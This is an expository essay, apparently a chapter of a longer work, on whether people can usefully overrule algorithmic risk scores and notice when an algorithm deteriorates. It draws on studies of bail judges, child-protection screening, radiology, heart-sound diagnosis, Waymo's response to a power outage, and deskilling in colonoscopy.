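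Referring only the least certain cases when reviewers are busy works well if the extra demand is unrelated to changed conditions, as on a holiday weekend. It works less well when conditions have changed, because the system ranks cases by its confidence, which the change has made unreliable. The system first drops from the queue the cases with the highest confidence, including any it gets wrong.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this capacity problem in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other cars to swerve around them.

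The taxis were designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a vehicle may also ask for a confirmation check before it crosses. This had worked in smaller outages. On that Saturday the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some vehicles waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its vehicles to pull over.

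Each request may have been sensible by itself. When a car requests help at one broken traffic light, waiting a few seconds for an answer does little harm. When hundreds of lights fail together, the waiting itself becomes a hazard, and no rule based on one car's situation alone accounts for this. A court could have the same problem if defendants stayed in jail while their cases waited for a judge.

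Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the need for help. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company would update all its vehicles with information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo says it introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Whether fewer checks would be safe depends on how often a check changed what a car was about to do, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure.

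## People who can overrule a risk score

In most courts that use risk scores, the judge sees a score for every defendant and decides whether to follow it. No system assigns some cases to the algorithm and others to the judge. The judge can correct the algorithm's mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right.

### Who is better alone

The broadest evidence on this arrangement is the meta-analysis mentioned at the start, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision.

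To compare very different tasks, the researchers divided each gap in performance by the standard deviation of the results. The combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever party was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that one research team ran using the same set-up:

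| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would also have been right 69% of the time if they had followed the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and their own judgment on the rest. The review results therefore don't show that people knew when to trust the AI. But choosing at random between answers that are right 81% and 73% of the time can't produce 90% accuracy, so people must have used the AI's answers selectively on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

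There is also an arithmetical reason. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction helps only if the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the cases in which the person overrules it. Suppose the algorithm is right in a share $a$ of all cases, and the person overrules it whenever some doubt arises. The overrides improve accuracy only if

$$\frac{P(\text{doubt} \mid \text{algorithm wrong})}{P(\text{doubt} \mid \text{algorithm right})} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

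If the algorithm is right 60% of the time, overruling it because of a doubt reduces errors only if that doubt is more than 1.5 times as common when the algorithm is wrong as when it is right. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, the doubt has to be more than nine times as common. A vague unease about a defendant might meet the first threshold but is unlikely to meet the second.

A person's doubts can be that reliable for two reasons. The person may have private information, meaning a relevant fact that the algorithm doesn't have, like the professor's broken leg, or may weigh the shared information better. Research since Meehl suggests that people rarely weigh shared facts better than a formula does, so private information is the more promising source of reliable doubts. Many laboratory tasks leave it out, such as the hotel task, in which people and the AI read the same reviews.

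This limits what the meta-analysis can show about courts and hospitals, where people often know more than the algorithm. Many participants were also online workers rather than professionals, and the AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. But better AI would not necessarily have helped the combinations, since they fell short in the cases where the AI outperformed the humans.

### Learning when to trust the algorithm

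The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and were never told the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included participants who were told the correct answer after each case.

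The reanalysis compared the combination with the better party, as before, but separated the studies by whether people had feedback and whether the AI explained its answers:

| | Average difference, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All studies with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
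| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. The reanalysis suggests that this average combined two opposite effects, since an explanation may help people who can check it against the right answer but mislead people who can't.

The evidence for this is limited. Only 24 comparisons involved both explanations and feedback, and their average effect could be zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

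If feedback does matter, bail judges are badly placed to learn, since they get little of it and get it late.

### Overrides by 62 bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how well judges overrule a risk score. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for a defendant's record, charges and age, much as the PSA does, and recommends release or detention. Judges jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

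Some of those judges may have been stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared that judge with a rule that released the 80 with the lowest scores. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would do as well as this rule. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers used the city's near-random assignment of cases to judges, especially the results of judges who released almost everyone with a given score.

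At the same release rates, defendants released by the judges missed court or had a new arrest 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than random release, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. When the judges were compared with a modern machine-learning model instead, 95% did worse.

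Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or had a new arrest. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. This implies that jailed defendants were on average safer than released ones, although the estimate for them is imprecise. Releasing everyone would still have raised the number of defendants who missed court or were arrested from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100, because more people would have been free.

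Ten percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain this, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second. Experience, political party and how often a judge overruled the algorithm did not predict success. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

### Private information or better weighing?

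Judges can improve on an algorithm by weighing the same facts better or by using other information. To distinguish the two, Angelova and colleagues built models that each predicted a group of judges' decisions from the facts that the algorithm also used. If a model had done better than the algorithm, that would have meant those judges were weighing the shared facts better. If the judges did better than the model of their own decisions, they must have been using something other than those facts.

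The imitations of the better and worse judges performed almost identically, so neither group was weighing the shared facts better than the other. Both imitations did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the better judges outperformed their imitation, while the worse judges did worse than theirs, so private information seems to have helped the better judges and misled the worse ones.

Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Their private information included facts in the report that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless, and sometimes a pretrial officer's warning that the defendant posed a threat. The worse judges put too much weight on a missing telephone number or an address in another state, neither of which was a strong sign of risk, and too little on the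 officers' warnings, which did predict misconduct.

The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such a case. The judge hearing the case was usually not the one who had released the person, so the arrest was usually not feedback on that judge's own decision.

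The worse judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's. Their predictable use of the recorded facts, including those only judges considered, explained about 1 point of that gap. Most of the rest looks like inconsistency, which also made Dawes's judges less accurate than formulas fitted to their own opinions.

The successful judges may also have done better because of the release conditions they set. They ordered pretrial supervision 12.8 percentage points more often than the other judges, and drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 points more often. If those conditions prevented some missed court dates, part of these judges' success came from changing defendants' behaviour rather than predicting it more accurately.

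### The trial in Dane County

The study of 62 judges compared judges who had a score with the score itself. It had no comparable judges without a score, so it couldn't show whether having one helped. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared decisions made with and without a score. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of first bail hearings.

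Making the score available changed some decisions but did not detectably change outcomes. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that among defendants with the second-highest score for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Among all defendants, 28% of those whose hearings included the score had a new arrest, compared with 27% of the others. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change detectably either. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

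Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in this county, and it seemed that bail would prevent trouble from only about 5% of defendants. The other 95% would have behaved the same way whatever the court decided, so even a perfect prediction of risk could have changed little.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial to ask whether the PSA alone would have decided better than the judge. No group of defendants had their bail set by the formula alone, but the records contain much of the answer. These are the hearings in which the judge did not see the PSA:

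| | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge set cash bail | 89 | 149 |

A decision counts as a mistake here if it sets cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who then offends. Where the judge and the PSA agree, they make the same mistakes, so only the other 284 cases affect the comparison. In 195 of them the judge gave a signature bond, and the outcome is on record. If a quarter of those defendants had a new arrest, which was the overall rate in the interim data, the judge would have been wrong about 49 of them and the PSA about 146. Even if the PSA were right and the judge wrong in all 89 remaining cases, the PSA would still have made 8 more mistakes than the judge. The comparison can therefore favour the judge even though nobody knows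 what those 89 defendants would have done on a signature bond.

The full analysis, a more elaborate version of the same idea, found that the score did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy, and that the PSA alone would have led to many more unnecessary cash bail decisions. For violent crime, even someone who considered a missed offence nearly three times as bad as an unnecessary bail decision should prefer the judge's decisions to the PSA's. The researchers also gave the facts the PSA uses to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge.

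### Child protection

The most favourable field evidence comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). When someone reports that a child there may be suffering abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator. The teams investigate about 30% of reports. In the trial, they could see a risk score for some families and not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, starting in November 2020.

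The score, from 1 to 20, estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services. It left out the new allegation because state servers did not hold the text of new reports and because the agency wanted workers to have some information that the algorithm didn't. A family with a long history might score 20 even if the latest report described nothing that the law counts as abuse. A child with no history might get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, though state law required an investigation in that case.

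Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. If access to the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 4.6% of the time, so the evidence is not overwhelming. Some of the study's more striking findings, such as a 60% drop in the number of children with the most extreme levels of harm, came from analyses the researchers had not planned.

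Teams with the score investigated the same share of reports as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so following the score does not explain this result. They did choose different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% otherwise. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and changes in a family's situation more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider what the latest report added. Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those in which the notes expressed uncertainty.

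This is good evidence that a score can help people, but the evidence for complementarity is weaker. The law did not allow a trial in which the score alone decided, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Workers who had the score did better than this estimate, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The algorithm alone would also have sent investigators to many more Hispanic and low-income families.

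The model was trained on reports made between 2010 and 2014. Its score still predicted hospital visits in the trial, even though the training data were at least six years old and the trial began during the pandemic. The trial did not test whether the workers would have noticed if the score had become inaccurate.

A second trial also found benefits. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a study of 4,752 child referrals, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomly gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score alongside the usual records. Unlike the Colorado teams, supervisors with the score acted more on the cases it marked as risky. They placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

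### Why the results differ

These studies seem to conflict, but they made different comparisons:

| | People with the score compared with people alone | People with the score compared with the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic judges | Not tested | Worse for about 90% of judges |
| Dane County | No measurable difference | Better, because less harsh |
| Colorado social workers | Fewer injuries | Better on the estimate, but within the margin of error |
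| Northampton supervisors | Fewer later reports | Not reported |

The two bail studies disagree most sharply. The algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but did worse than the judge in Dane County. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers treated strictness. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which tests who ranks defendants better. The Dane County study compared the judge with the PSA's recommendations without matching their strictness. In the hearings held without the score, the formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. Since most defendants stay out of trouble, a stricter rule will make more mistakes even if it ranks people just as well. Dane County could have reduced those mistakes by changing its formula, without improving the predictions.

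The Dane County result also comes from a single judge in the interim data, who may have been one of the skilled minority. The studies also differ in what people knew that the algorithm did not. The Colorado workers had the allegation itself, the most important fact about the case, while the mid-Atlantic judges had a few extra facts in a report and little guidance on what they meant. And because the Colorado workers decided in teams, some of the inconsistency that made individual judges unreliable may have averaged out.

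When sentencing, judges may also overrule a score for reasons unrelated to prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied risk scores used for sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient towards young defendants, even though young people reoffend more. Angelova and colleagues point out that the law lets sentencing judges pursue several aims at once, whereas bail judges in the city they studied had only one. Data on reoffending therefore can't show whether a lenient sentence for a 19-year-old reflects a poor prediction or a reasonable view about how to punish the young.

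### Designs that narrow discretion

If most overrides do harm and a few do a lot of good, a court could try to keep only the good ones. For example, it could ask people for facts the model lacks instead of their own estimate of the risk.

The case for this comes partly from research on how people use advice. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, had people forecast demand for products after seeing an algorithm's forecast. Participants tended to average the two forecasts, giving their own about the same weight whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. A judge who did this would make two opposite mistakes:

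| | Algorithm's estimate | Judge's own estimate | Average of the two | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge knows nothing extra | 20% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Judge knows a decisive fact | 20% | 70% | 45% | 60% |

In both cases the judge reads the record as 10 points riskier than it is. In the second, the judge also knows a fact that raises the risk by 40 points. Averaging the judge's estimate with the algorithm's gives a result that is too high in the first case and too low in the second. The judge would get both right by keeping the algorithm's estimate in the first case and adding 40 points to it in the second. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people did better when they could see which facts the algorithm had used, and better still when the task directed them to adjust only for facts it had not used.

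It is hard to know how many points a fact is worth. The algorithm can't determine this because it has no data on the fact, and the judges who overreacted to missing telephone numbers show that people may misjudge it. A court could limit such errors by allowing adjustments only for facts that research has linked to risk. But once the court has that research, it could add those facts to the algorithm.

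Another approach is to limit how far a person can move the estimate. With a limit of 10 points, a judge who misread the record badly could do only modest harm. In the second case above, though, the judge could raise the estimate only to 30%, half the true risk. A limit therefore works best where judges rarely know a decisive fact that the score leaves out, because when they do, it blocks the overrides that justify having a judge.

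Some agencies require action above a certain score, as Pittsburgh has done by sending an investigator to any family above a high threshold. Grimon and Mills tested whether such a rule would have helped in Colorado. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above average when they could. A mandatory rule might therefore have protected children when teams did not have the score, but would have added little once they did, because they were already finding most of the children at greatest risk.

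A court could also show the judge the score only when it is likely to help. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* used the Dane County data to find the best rule of this kind. Under that rule, the judge sees the PSA only for defendants who have fairly high scores for missing court and for new arrests, and a warning flag for violence. The rule reduced the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

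Courts could instead let only the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrule it, but Angelova and colleagues found that their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a narrower approach from Rambachan's New York study, which replaced judges' decisions with a model's only where the judges made systematic mistakes. This improved on the judges alone. Whether replacing all of their decisions would help depended on assumptions about how to weigh jail against misconduct.

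Finally, a court could make judges less willing to overrule the score without forbidding them to do so. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail cases in which some judges received an explicit recommendation as well as a prediction. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame if the defendant reoffended.

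Pressure to follow advice doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

### The objection to "better together"

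Solove and Matsumi, the legal scholars who named the "Better Together Argument", consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. They argue that humans and machines decide in fundamentally different ways, so their judgements are hard to combine. A machine relies on what it can quantify, and its score may crowd out facts that can't be quantified. The decision then becomes a question about the score rather than a judgement about a person. They add that people are often bad at reviewing a machine's output, so putting a person in charge may offer little protection.

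The study of 62 judges supports the last point, since most of them made worse decisions by overruling the algorithm. The Colorado trial is the best evidence against the claim that a score pushes other information aside. There, workers with the score wrote more about family circumstances, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. But unlike a court that simply adds a score to the judge's file, the agency had arranged for this. It kept the allegation out of the algorithm, trained workers not to rely on the score alone, and had them hear the full report before seeing the score.

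The favourable studies provide less evidence about moral judgement. Social workers and their agency largely agreed that the aim was to keep children safe, and hospital records could show whether they had succeeded. Sentencing judges have no comparable measure of how heavily to weigh a defendant's youth against the risk of another crime.

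## Whether people notice that an algorithm has become unreliable

A judge who knows that a defendant is in hospital can overrule the risk score for that defendant, though the tool may still be reliable for everyone else. Noticing that the tool itself has deteriorated is a different skill, which requires comparing many cases over time, usually before anyone knows the outcomes. Premise 5 requires some of both skills, but the case for keeping people as a backup when conditions change depends mainly on the second, because people who don't notice the deterioration have no reason to start trusting the tool less.

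Even single errors are hard to catch. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. The clearest estimate of this bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

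### A heart-sound classifier that fails

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) reports the most direct test of whether doctors notice that an AI system is deteriorating. In the test, 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from the system. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

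The researchers told all participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. They wrote the recommendations themselves so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and none in the last. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they judged the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation, a technique meant to stop people from accepting advice without thinking.

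Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors, but less accurate than the judge-first group was before seeing the AI's recommendations. That group's unassisted accuracy did not decline significantly. From the second block on, then, the participants would have been more accurate without the AI.

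Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. In the last block, a participant who understood what was happening could have got all ten right by reversing every recommendation.

Judging first didn't help overall. In the last block, people who judged first were less accurate (52%) than those who saw the recommendation first (65%).

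Participants also saw a picture of each sound, but in the last block the researchers deliberately used a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. The results from that block could therefore reflect the mismatch as well as the bad advice. The mismatch alone probably had a limited effect on accuracy, because the judge-first group's unassisted accuracy held up with the same mismatched material, though those figures come from only 24 people. The blocks also always came in the same order, and no group worked with a system that stayed reliable, so nobody knows how many people would have reported a decline that hadn't happened.

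The experiment was also artificial. Real doctors have a patient in front of them, and real systems rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

### Why disagreement is hard to interpret

The participants had a respectable reason to defer. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings, the AI is right about a share $a$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, and the probability that it is the AI is

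$$\frac{0.8\,(1-a)}{0.8\,(1-a) + 0.2\,a}$$

If the AI is 96% accurate, as advertised, the doctor has a 14% chance of being right when they disagree, and should nearly always accept the AI's answer. That chance rises to 73% if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 60%, and the doctor should then usually keep their own answer. A doctor who still believes the old figure will treat each new disagreement as further evidence of their own mistakes. Something like this may have happened in the experiment. The judge-first group became less confident in its unassisted answers from block to block, although those answers were no less accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants questioned themselves instead of the AI.

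How could anyone detect the problem without knowing the right answers? One clue is how often the AI agrees with them. If a person is right a share $h$ of the time, the expected rate of agreement is

$$ha + (1-h)(1-a)$$

For a doctor who is right 80% of the time, the four blocks would have produced this:

| AI's accuracy | Expected agreements in ten cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7.4 |
| 60% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
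| 0% | 2.0 |

A fall from about seven agreements to about six is easy to put down to chance. In general, agreement falls by only $2h-1$ times the drop in the AI's accuracy. For a judge who predicts reoffending correctly 60% of the time, the multiplier is 0.2. If a risk tool's accuracy dropped from 70% to 60%, the judge would agree with it 52% of the time instead of 54%, a change too small to notice.

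*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) proposes that people without feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them on the cases they feel sure about. This strategy is sensible if people are more accurate when they are more confident, because $h$ is then higher on those cases and a failing model is easier to notice. It works less well for people whose confidence is misplaced, or is falling because they keep disagreeing with a machine they believe to be excellent.

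People adjust when a failure is severe and persists. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which an AI's chess advice went from 80% good to 20% good after 20 positions. Participants chose a good move about 70% of the time just before the change, 21% over the next five positions, and 33% over the five after that. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not worsen comparably. By the end, only about 8% of participants had recovered to 90% of their earlier performance.

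With more practice, people can learn a lot about an unreliable system. Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use an AI's stated confidence to predict whether it would be correct. Some faced an AI that was systematically overconfident, and others faced one whose confidence was reversed, so that it was more often right when its stated confidence was lower. Participants in every condition improved over 50 trials. But judging the AI was their whole task, whereas a doctor has to notice a change in a system they already trust while trying to diagnose a patient.

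### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

Two older experiments tested people on cases unlike those in a model's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained simple models on defendants aged about 25 and over, then tested them on older and younger defendants. In another task, the models learned to identify people's professions from long online biographies and then had to do so from short ones. For each task the researchers recruited 1,296 online workers, some of whom worked without any AI help. These are the percentages correct for people and the AI working separately:

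| | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating pretrial release | 60.9 | 55.9 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 60.0 | 54.5 | 65.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 68.4 | 84.1 | 76.6 |

Premise 3 requires before-and-after figures, and these support it. People's accuracy fell by about five points on younger defendants, while the AI's fell by 13 and nine points. But people only drew roughly level with the AI, and both were then close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also chose the age limits and test samples to make the AI's decline as large as possible, so the size of that decline is little evidence of how models usually perform.

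People who had the AI's help did significantly worse than the AI alone on familiar cases. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, largely because the AI had become less accurate. In some versions of the criminal justice tasks, people with the AI's help did slightly better than the AI alone, though never by a statistically significant margin. People who could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed found the help more useful, but they were no more accurate and were more likely to fixate on age and race.

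In the criminal justice tasks, Liu and colleagues found that participants relied less on the AI when cases were unfamiliar to it, agreeing with fewer of its wrong predictions about younger defendants. With the biographies, participants agreed with the AI more on the unfamiliar cases. Chiang and Yin, in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2021), also found that people relied more on a model when the data had shifted, because they thought they were doing worse on those cases themselves. People seem to rely more on a model when they find a case difficult, even when the case is just as unfamiliar to the model.

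A system could tell people which cases are unfamiliar to the model if they can't recognize those cases themselves. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues had people adjust an AI's numerical predictions, some for cases like its training data and some for outliers. The ideal adjustments were larger for outliers, but participants adjusted both kinds by amounts that were too similar. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the ideal than those of participants who saw only one kind of case. People could evidently settle on a suitable level of trust when all the cases were of one kind, but had trouble changing it from case to case.

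A warning on outliers reduced the distance from the ideal by 35%, a reassuring label on ordinary cases by 28%, and both together by 49%. This is the most encouraging result from these experiments, and the labels would be easy to adopt. But the warning depends on the recorded facts looking unusual, so it would miss a change in how ordinary facts relate to outcomes, as would the detectors that route single cases to people.

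### Miscalculated scores in Pittsburgh

The best evidence that people can notice when an algorithm has become unreliable comes from real child protection work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, who decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score between 1 and 20. Because of a technical fault, some of the facts behind the score were wrongly entered as zero, so the score shown was sometimes too low or too high. The researchers later calculated the correct scores.

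The workers followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones. Of the cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and to around 30% of the rest. The highest-risk cases carried a label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a labeled case without investigation. They sent investigators to 66% of all labeled cases, but to 57% of those labeled by mistake. When the fault left the label off a case that should have had it, they were about as likely to send investigators as when the label appeared, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

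Later outcomes also supported the workers' choices. Of the underestimated cases they investigated in the 11-to-15 group, more than half led to the family receiving services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores.

The workers apparently corrected many individual scores without noticing that the system was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the facts behind each score, which implies that they did not. They could have corrected the scores without detecting it by giving their own reading of each case a lot of weight, since anyone who does so will depart more often from a wrong score than from a right one.

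The comparison may make the workers' decisions look better matched to the true score than they were. The recalculated scores used later versions of the records, in which the roles of the adults in a case had sometimes changed, and an investigation may have led to some of those changes. The researchers think such changes affected scores much less than the fault did.

### Does other information explain the contrast?

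Doctors went along with bad recommendations, but call workers resisted bad scores, perhaps because they had more information. They heard the allegation, which the score left out, and could open the county's records and see a family's history that the tool had counted as zero. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed.

Access to the evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors had it too. They could replay each heart sound as often as they liked, and the judge-first group had already reached a more accurate answer before the AI's recommendation drew some of them away from it. But the AI's recommendation addressed the same question, using the same recording, and the AI had a reputation for being right 96% of the time. The call workers' score estimated future risk, which was only one of the things they had to consider, and nobody expected them to follow it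 every time. It probably matters both whether people have an independent source of information and whether the tool's output is a verdict or one consideration among several. No study has varied these conditions separately, so their relative importance is a guess.

The Pittsburgh fault was also relatively easy for people to correct, because the tool had the wrong facts and they could look up the right ones in a few clicks. After a bail reform, the tool would have the right facts about each defendant, but those facts would indicate a different level of risk than before, so a judge who checked the records would find no errors.

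### Losing the skill

People can back up a failing algorithm only if they can still do the task without it, and they may lose that ability after relying on the algorithm for years. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. AI systems now highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after Polish clinics introduced such a system, experienced doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before.

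*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection rates, the study covered only 19 doctors, and it did not report how long they spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

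Later work is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
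| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly from before using AI to afterwards. The less experienced doctors improved significantly while using AI, but the part of that improvement that seemed to last disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a growth afterwards compared with before had a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Budzyń and colleagues reported a fall equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below that range. The two studies counted different things, though. The Norwegian experts also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

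The designs also differ. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI when the researchers retested them, whereas those in the earlier study still used it in some procedures but not in others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might fade once the AI is gone. In a sudden failure, however, the doctor has to take over straight away, before any lost skill could return. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady, which a journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called a reassuring signal. But ordinary experience over those three years could have hidden a loss.

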